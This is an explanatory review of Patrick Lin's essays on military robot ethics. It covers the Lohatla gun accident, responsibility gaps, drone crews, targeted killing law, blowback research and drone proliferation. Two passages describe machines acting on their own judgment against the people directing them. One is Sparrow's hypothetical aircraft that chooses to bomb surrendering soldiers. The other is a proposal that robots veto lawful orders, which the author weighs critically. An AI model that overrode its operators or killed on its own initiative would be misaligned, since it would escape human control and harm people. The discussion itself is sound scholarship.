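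The deadliest accident happened on 12 October 2007 at Lohatla, an army training ground in South Africa. A computerised anti-aircraft gun swung 90 degrees to the left, along a line of other guns, and fired, killing nine soldiers. Lin writes that a robotic cannon "went haywire" and wounded 14 more. ITWeb's early coverage also gave 14 injured and mentioned a possible software glitch, but the official count was 15. Lin and Ford add that the gun emptied two 250-round magazines, as Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) reported in *9 killed in army horror* the day after the accident. The defence minister described a much shorter burst. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) puts it at an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds.

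A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the linkage to the gearbox that turns the gun, so the accident did not result from a decision by the robot. The board and the police also cleared the software, and therefore its programmer, and found no human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disagreed about the negligence. He told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which keep it from swinging outside a set arc, seemed to be missing. Technicians had finished repairing the gun immediately before the accident.

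The case against the manufacturer looks stronger than the case against anyone Lin names first. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country and that the maker had not told South Africa. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns. Whoever left off the end-stops may share the blame. The government did not publish the full findings at the time, and an opposition politician was still demanding them under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*.

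Military manufacturers in the United States already have something like the release that Lin imagined. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company can escape liability for a design defect if it followed reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and warned the government of any dangers that the company knew about and the government did not. A company that kept quiet about a failed pin would probably lose this protection.

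### The responsibility gap

Responsibility is harder to assign when nothing breaks. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer controls a machine's design. It passes control to the operator by explaining in a manual how the machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as described.

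A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The operator followed the manual, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that neither can fairly be blamed, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

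Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, bases an argument against autonomous weapons on the same problem. He imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If the aircraft really chose to do this, he argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander, who neither ordered nor foresaw it. The machine cannot be blamed either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. But he holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that killing people when no one can answer for it treats them "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

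Most critics argue that someone is responsible. A commander who releases a weapon he knows is unpredictable risks other people's lives, and armies already punish recklessness. Lin and colleagues considered a simple rule that the commanding officer is always responsible, but worried that it would let off a manufacturer or procurement officer who had allowed a defect through. Other philosophers suggest that a senior person could sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That would give a court a defendant, but it would not make the general who signed as guilty as someone who had ordered the bombing.

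*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* makes a more basic objection, that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Sparrow's aircraft has to be independent enough that its makers are not to blame, but not so much of an agent that it can be blamed itself. No existing weapon is clearly like that. If a machine only does what people built and trained it to do, those people remain responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead considers whether punishing a sophisticated robot could make sense.

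The debate has since focused less on whether a single responsibility gap exists. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps: in blame for harm, in explaining one's actions to those affected, in officials' answerability to the public, and in engineers' and users' sense of their duty to prevent harm. The division is useful because a general who accepted blame in advance might fill the first gap and leave the other three open. Some philosophers now argue that AI makes many people responsible.

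Victims may be no better off when many people share responsibility than when nobody is responsible. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber. People made every decision, but the Pentagon blamed misread evidence and poor communication, and punished nobody. Sparrow's worry that nobody will answer for deaths therefore applies to institutions as well as to autonomous machines.

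Governments have mostly settled the principle of human responsibility by declaration. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Their negotiators then had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to propose elements of a new agreement on autonomous weapons. For civilian products, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product and prevent makers from using contracts to avoid liability to injured people. For European consumers, these rules largely answer Lin's question about licence agreements.

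### The refused order and the duty to find out

Lin asks whether a robot could refuse an order to destroy a safehouse after detecting that it is full of noncombatants. He and his co-authors had already pointed out in 2008 that someone would have to answer for whatever followed the refusal, and that human soldiers might start refusing orders more often too.

Grimal and Pollard argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that robots should be able to veto human orders. They compare this veto to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot's mistake. American soldiers may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German soldiers may also disobey one that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. Grimal and Pollard would have the robot reject even a lawful order if it detected human error behind it. They also want the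 robot to look for motives such as revenge.

They acknowledge that their analogy has a weakness, because a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. False alarms could also be a serious problem for a robot that can veto strikes. Suppose commanders order 1,000 strikes on houses, 100 of which contain civilians. A robot that detects civilians 90% of the time, and wrongly reports them in 10% of the other houses, would refuse 90 strikes correctly and 90 by mistake. Some of the mistaken refusals might lead to soldiers' deaths.

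A better design might have the robot pause and report what it has seen. The commander would then know about the civilians, and could be guilty of a war crime if he went ahead with an unlawful attack. A warning would work almost as well as a veto, except when the commander is willing to ignore it. A veto on firing seems worth having for those cases, since it is much less dangerous than letting the robot choose its own targets.

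Lin also asks whether being able to gather better intelligence creates a duty to gather it. To a large extent it does, because Protocol I's duty to take feasible precautions includes checking that a target is not civilian. If a drone is already overhead and the attack can wait, the crew must use it to check, but a commander need not delay an urgent attack for a drone hundreds of miles away. The feasibility standard also reduces the temptation to stay ignorant, because a commander who could easily have checked cannot use not knowing as a defense. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

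Lin also asks whether a robotic boat must rescue drowning sailors, and cites the Laconia incident of 1942, in which he says submarine commanders refused to do so. In fact, the German submarine that sank the *Laconia* rescued survivors until an American bomber attacked it. Admiral Dönitz ordered his crews to stop such rescues only after the attack.

### Fatigue, detachment and trauma among drone crews

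Until robots make such decisions, much depends on the crews. Lin raises three problems: fatigue, the fear that distance makes crews callous, and a real risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from watching people closely before and after killing them.

There is good evidence of exhaustion among drone pilots. Days after the essay appeared, the press reported an Air Force study in which 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots had high levels of operational stress. Long hours and frequent shift changes were among the main causes.

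PTSD is less common among drone operators than the essay might suggest. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators for a study published in 2014, and 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment. In a 2013 study of medical records, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between pilots of drones and crewed aircraft after adjusting for age, deployments and other factors. Both studies may have missed cases, because a diagnosis can end a flying career. Even so, neither supports the reports Lin and Ford cite that operators are more likely to suffer PTSD than soldiers on the battlefield.

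Detachment is harder to measure. In a 2017 experiment by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues, volunteers who thought they were killing ladybirds by remote control killed more of them than volunteers in the same room as the insects. That supports the critics a little, but killing insects is a poor model for the work of a crew that has watched a man for weeks. In Stanford CIS's *Drones and Everything After*, Peter Asaro says that drone operators have much more intimacy with their targets than traditional pilots, and sometimes have to count the bodies. A pilot in USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The Killing Machines* recalls seeing two men in the front of a truck and exactly what kind of gun was in the back. These accounts show that crews see a great deal, but not how that affects their decisions to fire.

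### Interrogation without a doctor

Some interrogators have used doctors to monitor prisoners under torture, which violates the doctors' duty to do no harm. Lin speculates that a robot could replace the doctors, since it has taken no oath and would not go too far out of malice.

Replacing the doctor with a machine solves a problem for the medical profession but does not help the prisoner. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) quotes the UN Convention against Torture, which defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering for purposes such as getting information, when a public official does it, instigates it or consents to it. The definition does not mention doctors or malice, so an officer who calmly sets a machine to hurt a prisoner is still torturing him.

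Lepora and Millum measure complicity by how much a person helps the torturer and shares the torturer's aims. By that standard, an engineer who knowingly builds the monitoring robot could be at least as complicit as the doctor it replaces. They also argue that if the prisoner wants treatment, a doctor should sometimes stay and provide it, even if doing so makes the doctor somewhat complicit. A doctor may also refuse to continue, or may report the abuse later. A robot built to serve the interrogators would probably do neither, so replacing the doctor could leave the prisoner worse off.

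McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, worries that nobody might be liable for torture by an autonomous interrogator, and proposes an additional protocol to the UN Convention Against Torture that would explicitly ban torture by machine. The convention already covers officials who order torture or knowingly allow it. Her protocol would matter more if a robot told only to get information began hurting a prisoner on its own, because it would then be hard to prove that anyone intended the pain.

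### Assassination and the American legal case

In a single paragraph on targeted killing, Lin says it is an open question whether the drone strikes are assassinations, because neither international nor American law clearly defines the word. His example is Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. It forbids anyone working for the US government to engage in assassination but does not define it. President Ford had issued the first such ban in 1976, after a Senate committee exposed CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders.

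Government lawyers read the ban on assassination narrowly. In a 1989 memorandum, W. Hays Parks concluded that killing a legitimate target in wartime or in self-defence was not assassination. Lin is right that the ban does not define the term, but on this reading the omission matters little, because whether the ban applies depends on whether the killing is lawful on other grounds.

Lin then sets out two views of killing people by name. One is that naming people is a way to select targets when the enemy wears no uniform. Armies have long done something similar. In 1943, for example, American pilots shot down the plane carrying Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. The other view is that a list of names declares people outlaws without due process, which the Union Army's Lieber Code prohibited in 1863. Yamamoto's uniform showed that he was a combatant, but attackers have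 to rely on secret intelligence to identify a man in ordinary clothes, and if it is wrong they may kill a civilian. The argument for some kind of independent check is therefore much stronger when the target wears no uniform.

The CIA's role in the strikes goes back to a secret memorandum in which President Bush authorised it to kill members of al-Qaeda. Carnegie Council notes that the killings were called "anticipatory self-defence". Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the fullest public defence in March 2010. He said that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, that Congress had authorised force in 2001, and that the country could also act in self-defence. He argued that a state fighting on either basis did not have to give a target legal process before killing him.

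Six weeks before Lin's briefing, a CIA drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government accused of planning attacks. In March 2012 Attorney General Eric Holder said the Constitution guaranteed citizens due process but not necessarily a hearing in court. American judges never ruled on whether the killing was lawful. They dismissed a lawsuit al-Awlaki's father brought before the killing and another filed after it.

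Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, had criticised the programme in a 2010 report. He accepted that a drone was no more illegal than any other weapon that fires missiles. But he wrote that outside armed conflict, a state may kill only when strictly necessary to save life, and that a killing planned in advance will almost never qualify. He also warned of a "PlayStation" mentality among drone crews. His main complaint was secrecy, because nobody outside the government could check whom the CIA killed or why. A CIA spokeswoman replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agency's operations were lawful by design and subject to "close oversight within our government", which did not address Alston's call for oversight from outside it.

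Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, went further in her study of the strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2009. She argued that the United States was not in an armed conflict there, so the rules of policing applied, which do not allow firing missiles at suspects. She also objected that CIA officers had no right to take part in combat. Lin mentions only that the agency is not formally military, but this means its officers lack the immunity that soldiers have for lawful acts of war, and another country could prosecute them for murder. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell later extended her opposition to machines that choose their own targets.

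The dispute is mainly about where the war was. Koh's view allowed the CIA to kill a known al-Qaeda commander asleep in a Pakistani village, as long as the strike was proportionate. On O'Connell's view, the authorities had to try to arrest him. Koh's position was reasonable near the Afghan border, where fighters crossed over to attack American troops. It was weaker in Yemen and Somalia, which were less connected to that fighting and where the government relied more on a loose idea of an "imminent" threat. Under a Justice Department paper leaked in 2013, a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

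### Changes in the rules after 2011

In May 2013 President Obama tightened the policy for strikes outside active war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be unfeasible, and officials needed "near certainty" that no civilians would die. President Trump replaced these rules in 2017, dropping the requirement of an imminent threat and giving commanders more freedom. In January 2020 he ordered the drone strike that killed Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general, which extended targeted killing from militants to a senior official of a state. President Biden brought back tighter limits in 2022, generally requiring the president's approval for a strike. The rules of all three presidents were policies that a successor could change without Congress, and none of them defined assassination.

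Trump loosened the rules again in 2025. That September his administration began attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and it had killed more than 100 people by the end of December. It told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. This extended Koh's argument far beyond its original setting, because al-Qaeda had attacked the United States and Congress had authorised force in response. Neither Congress nor any court had approved a war on smugglers. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, described the strikes as extrajudicial killing and called for them to end.

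In the first attack, on 2 September, American forces fired a second time and killed two survivors who were clinging to the wreck. The administration defended the second strike as a lawful attempt to destroy the boat. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual lists firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, which American soldiers must refuse.

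## Backlash, deception and the spread of drones to rivals

Even a lawful strike can end up harming the country that carried it out, an effect usually called blowback. Butt (2019), in *Article Review 108*, notes that the word originally covered any unintended consequence of a secret mission, but most people now use it to mean retaliation. Lin predicts retaliation in the 2011 essay without using the word. In Stanford CIS's *Military 2.0*, the advance text of his 2010 paper, he mostly uses "blowback" for the effects of military technology on civilian society at home.

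### Cowardice and recruitment

Lin argues in the essay that because the United States sends machines where it might have sent people, its enemies conclude that Americans are afraid to fight man to man, and call them cowardly and dishonourable. He says this resentment makes those enemies more determined and gives them propaganda, which brings in recruits. He had made the same point in the 2010 paper.

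Careless talk can make the resentment worse. In Lin's example, a US military officer was responding in a broadcast interview to the concern that drones make war easier to wage. The officer compared drones to the sling David used against Goliath, since both are long-range weapons and both, presumably, have righteousness on their side. Lin objects that America's adversaries might not be Christian. The comparison also casts the United States as David, but most listeners abroad would have seen it as Goliath, since China, the second-largest military spender, spent only about a seventh as much, according to Lin's 2010 paper.

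Studies, mostly of Pakistan, conflict on whether drone strikes increase terrorism. Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared the seven districts of the tribal areas week by week from January 2007 to September 2011. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all the districts at once, such as heavy snow or a religious festival. The average district had 0.88 militant attacks a week, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. They estimated that the number of people killed or hurt also fell in those weeks, by nearly 25 percentage points. They found no basis for concluding that either effect lasted beyond the week of the strike.

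*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* estimates that the American programme cut insurgent attacks by about nine to thirteen a month, in an area that had suffered around 21 a month the year before. The damage from the strikes was too small to account for the whole drop, and fear of the drones may explain much of it. Militants who expected to be targets moved around less, communicated less and trusted one another less.

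Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tried to solve a problem in most such studies, which is that the United States does not time its strikes at random. If it strikes because an attack is coming, the strike will seem to have caused the attack, while a strike on militants who are too busy moving house to fight will seem to have reduced their attacks.

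Mahmood and Jetter therefore used wind to isolate the effect of the strikes. Drones fly less on gusty days, and gusts probably don't affect terrorism in any other way, so extra attacks after calm days should be due to the strikes. They estimated that 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 caused up to 19% of all terror attacks in Pakistan, with more than 3,000 deaths. Anti-American protests and online searches for radical Islamist terms also increased.

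Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, reproduced all these results, and the main ones held up in three of four further checks. The link between wind and strikes disappeared in the fourth, which adjusted for differences between years. In 2013 and 2014, windier days even tended to have more strikes. The original result seems to depend on calmer years having more strikes, and those years may have differed in many other ways that affected terrorism, so the figure of 3,000 deaths is much less reliable than it looks.

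In *Drone strikes targeting terrorist leaders could increase terrorism*, Martin describes a study by Anouk Rigterink that also relied on chance. Rigterink looked at 137 strikes aimed at individual leaders and compared those that killed the leader with those that missed, since hitting or missing seemed to be mostly luck. In three of the six months after a hit, the leader's group carried out roughly 50% to 70% more attacks than after a miss. Many of the attacks were on civilians, and some groups split. Rigterink concluded that the new leaders had trouble controlling their men. If so, the extra violence came from existing members rather than new recruits.

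These findings conflict less than they seem. Militants may attack less while drones are overhead but more after their commander is killed. Rigterink compared successful strikes with failed ones, so her result does not show what would have happened without any strikes. Johnston and Sarbahi looked at the weeks and places in which strikes occurred, while Mahmood and Jetter looked at terrorism across Pakistan. None of these studies counted recruits, and Johnston and Sarbahi state that their data could not show whether recruitment rose.

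Shah (2018), in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback*, concluded that strikes had little effect on recruitment. He interviewed 147 residents of North Waziristan, the most heavily bombed district. According to The Monkey Cage's *Does U.S. drone warfare in countries like Pakistan really cause blowback* (2018), he found broad support for the strikes there. In similar studies, locals said the drones hit the "sinners" and not the "innocent".

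Butt praises Shah for reporting these views but points out that he relied on a convenience sample of displaced people. Four polls of the wider tribal areas between 2010 and 2017 found that 59% to 76% of respondents opposed the strikes. Across Pakistan in 2014, 66% disapproved and 3% approved. Opinion is also a poor guide to recruitment, because very few people who hate a policy take up arms over it. Those who do may act years later, so a year with little violence does not prove that nobody was radicalised.

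Butt also objects to counting only new anti-American terrorists as blowback. In North Waziristan, the strikes set off a hunt for spies, and the Taliban executed hundreds of tribal elders and their relatives. Researchers used 12 billion phone records to study civilians near 74 strikes in Yemen, and Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* reports that people who survived a nearby strike changed how they moved and communicated. These harms fell on Pakistanis and Yemenis, whereas Lin was warning his audience about harm to the United States.

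There is less evidence for Lin's argument about cowardice. Testing it would require comparing drone strikes with equally deadly strikes by crewed jets. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square, did cite drones when he pleaded guilty, but he complained that they killed women and children, and he also condemned the occupation of Muslim lands. Brookings' *Is the U.S. drone program in Yemen working* argues that the strikes showed Yemenis how readily their leaders would cede sovereignty to Washington. Strikes by crewed jets would have given people the same grounds for anger. Lin may well have been right that the drone strikes caused resentment, but he probably overestimated how much the absence of a pilot mattered.

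### Is remote killing dishonourable?

Some Western writers share the feeling Lin attributed to America's enemies. The Carnegie Council's *The New Assassination Bureau* (2012) argues that a warrior's honour depends on being able to look the enemy in the face. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Innocence & Impotence* (2026), a former CIA employee recalls colleagues, many of them veterans, discussing whether drone operators on the Ukrainian front could be called aces. They decided the title felt unearned because the operators were too safe and too far away. The essay also argues that distance harms the operators by keeping them from reckoning with what they have done.

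That last claim is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Predator crews who watched a man for weeks and then counted the bodies. Strawser's argument against needless risk also counts against exposing soldiers to danger for the sake of honour. The charge of cowardice may be losing its value as propaganda, since a government that fights with drones will find it awkward to call remote killing cowardly. Iran launched thousands of cheap drones in the war that began in February 2026, as panellists explained at the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*.

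### Blowback at home

The other kind of blowback Lin discusses arises because military inventions rarely stay in the military. The Pentagon created GPS and the network that grew into the internet. Lin's 2010 paper looks at what the military was funding at the time and tries to predict its effects on civilian life.

Lin first considers enhanced soldiers. The United States had about 23 million veterans, roughly one adult in ten. If the army gave soldiers great strength or a memory implant, they would eventually come home and compete with everyone else for jobs. He therefore wonders whether enhancements should be reversible and whether a veteran could refuse to have them reversed.

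Robots would also be used domestically, for policing and security. American law usually requires a warrant for a search but not for surveillance, and a robot that can detect a gun under a coat from across the street blurs the difference. The legal protections that armies and weapons makers have in war would not apply if a domestic security robot ran over a child. Lin does not think these problems are reasons to stop development. He notes that the internet caused problems with privacy and copyright, but hardly anyone concludes that it should not exist.

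He takes another argument more seriously as a reason not to build military robots at all, and credits it to critics including Noel Sharkey, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Like Galliott's objection to Strawser, it holds that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers. A machine that saves lives in each battle could therefore increase total deaths by causing more battles.

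Lin replies that this argument may have absurd implications. If safety makes war tempting, armies should also give up armour and battlefield medicine, and perhaps attack each other with acid, so that nobody would fight except as a last resort. A country that did this would also be at a disadvantage against rivals that did not. But critics can welcome the lower risk to soldiers and still ask for another check to replace the one it removes, such as a vote in the legislature before a campaign of strikes.

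The campaign in Pakistan gives the critics some support. Mahmood and Jetter's *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (2019) reports that Pakistan allowed neither American troops on the ground nor strikes by other aircraft. Most of the campaign would therefore probably not have happened without drones. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) also argues, more generally, that new technology can make the use of force more likely even while it reduces the risk to each individual.

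One of Lin's examples involves both kinds of blowback. Enemies who cannot shoot down a Predator might attack its pilots, who then worked near Las Vegas. Lin thought these pilots might be lawful targets even at home with their families after a shift. If so, drones would expose an American suburb to attack, even though they were meant to keep Americans away from the fighting.

### Fake vaccinators, robot mosquitoes and hacked robots

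Lin's main example of deception is the CIA's fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan, which tried to collect DNA samples that might help find Osama bin Laden. He writes that humanitarian workers faced suspicion and backlash as a result, though he gives no figures. He suggests that robotic mosquitoes could perhaps have taken the samples instead. He adds that the campaign could have been illegal as perfidy in an actual military conflict.

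Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely inviting trust in a legal protection. Lin uses the word more loosely when he says that posing as a Red Cross worker to get behind enemy lines is perfidy. Under the definition above, the disguise is not enough unless the impostor uses it to kill, injure or capture someone. A fake vaccinator who shot a patient in wartime would clearly qualify, while one who only took a blood sample would not, although the case becomes harder if soldiers use the sample to find the patient's house.

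In their 2016 chapter, Lin and Ford call the campaign unethical, which seems a fairer description of tricking families over their health than "very unwise", Lin's term in the essay. But they also drop the essay's condition that there must be a military conflict, which makes their use of "perfidy" less accurate than his.

Lin then extends the idea to robot insects. He argues that people ignore a mosquito much as they would ignore a Red Cross worker, so a spy agency that used a robot mosquito would exploit a similar trust. The comparison fails in law. An enemy leaves a Red Cross worker alone because the law protects her, but he ignores a robot mosquito because he thinks it is a real one, which makes the robot a form of camouflage.

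The same reasoning applies to Lin's Trojan horse, an enemy robot that the Americans capture, fit with a bug and send home. The enemy lets it back in because he thinks it is his own, not because he thinks the law protects it. Lin compares this to wearing the enemy's uniform, which he also calls perfidious. But an ordinary uniform does not entitle its wearer to protection from attack, so under this definition the disguise is not perfidy, even if another rule forbids it. By contrast, Lin mentions BEAR, a robot designed to carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield. If the law protected such a robot as medical equipment, hiding a bomb in one and sending it back to kill the medics would be perfidy.

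Lin's broader concern is that deception destroys what little trust remains between enemies and makes a lasting peace harder to reach. That concern does not depend on the legal definition. The fake vaccination campaign is his best example because the people it harmed most had no part in the deception. Real vaccinators need strangers to let them in, and parents who turn them away put their children at risk.

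A robot mosquito would have had the advantage of not damaging that trust, but it would still have taken blood from people without their consent, and it might not have stayed secret. Lin points out that people who believe in robotic spy-bugs may become more secretive, whether or not the bugs exist.

### When a spy robot causes a crisis

Countries have not traditionally treated spying as a reason to go to war. Lin thought the distinction between spying and war was becoming less clear, because a state could now do serious damage through computers alone. In 2011 the United States announced that it might answer a cyberattack with physical force, and one defence official said "maybe we'll put a missile down one of your smokestacks".

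Lin asks what would happen if a spy robot hurt a foreigner while trying to escape capture, or if the RQ-170 that Iran captured had crashed into a school. He defines war as armed conflict between political communities. By that definition, neither accident would be an act of war, because nobody would have chosen to attack. But the other government may have to respond before it knows the harm was accidental. It has no pilot to question, may not know whether the aircraft was armed, and has little reason to believe an agency that was spying on it.

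In other ways, having no pilot aboard makes a crisis easier to contain. There is no prisoner to put on trial or dead airman to avenge, and the quarrel over the RQ-170 remained diplomatic. Lin's more practical worry is about the defenses designers might add to prevent such losses. A self-destruct charge could go off in the wrong place, and a robot with a Taser or rubber bullets could kill someone. Letting an unarmed spy robot lose some secrets will often be less dangerous than giving it such defenses.

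### Rivals with the same machines

Lin wrote that over 50 nations had military robots or were developing them, and he named China, Iran and "Libyan rebels". A year earlier he had put the number at more than 40 besides the United States. Lin counts bomb-disposal machines and unarmed surveillance aircraft as military robots, so these totals include far more than armed drones. In November 2012 Carnegie Council listed ten countries with drones and said that only the United States, Britain and Israel had used armed ones in combat.

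More countries have acquired armed drones since then. Pakistan acquired them in September 2015, according to Martin, and by 2025 New America was describing a deadly Pakistani drone campaign inside Pakistan. French drones killed nearly 40 militants near Niger's border with Burkina Faso in June 2022. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive* uses evidence from eighteen countries, but that number is the size of a research sample and is not directly comparable to Lin's 50.

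Drone technology has spread between rivals of the United States. From about 2022 Iran, which was on Lin's list, gave Russia prefabricated parts and blueprints for a factory to build Iranian Shahed attack drones. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Russia had since improved the drones' guidance and targeting. According to early reports that she found credible, Russia was now supplying better versions to Iran. In the 2026 war Iran used drones against Gulf oil and gas plants, American tanker aircraft and radars, and an Amazon data centre.

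Lin was right that rivals would acquire drones and use them against the United States. But he expected them to have "the same technologies", and Iran mostly used much simpler drones. Its drones flew to coordinates programmed in advance and, as far as the panellists could tell, had no AI. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the United States was arguably behind in cheap, precise weapons like these.

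### Too much data and too little practice

Lin also worried that drones would collect more information than analysts could read, and that the agencies would get the blame if they missed a warning. Militaries have since turned to AI to sort it. Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting software, combines 170 sources of information. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the same panel that American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in about 38 days with AI assistance, which is roughly one every four minutes. AI may have solved much of the problem of reading the data, but people now have less time to check the results. McAuliffe warned that faster targeting makes it harder to be certain who the target is and to limit harm to civilians.

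Checking also takes skill, which people lose without practice. Lin compares intelligence officers who rely on robots to people who can no longer do arithmetic because they have calculators, and to surgeons who might forget how to operate by hand. Lin and Ford add that the problem is worse in national security, because an enemy will try to disable the machines. They cite a proposal to keep more humans in the loop so that people can still do the work when the robots fail.
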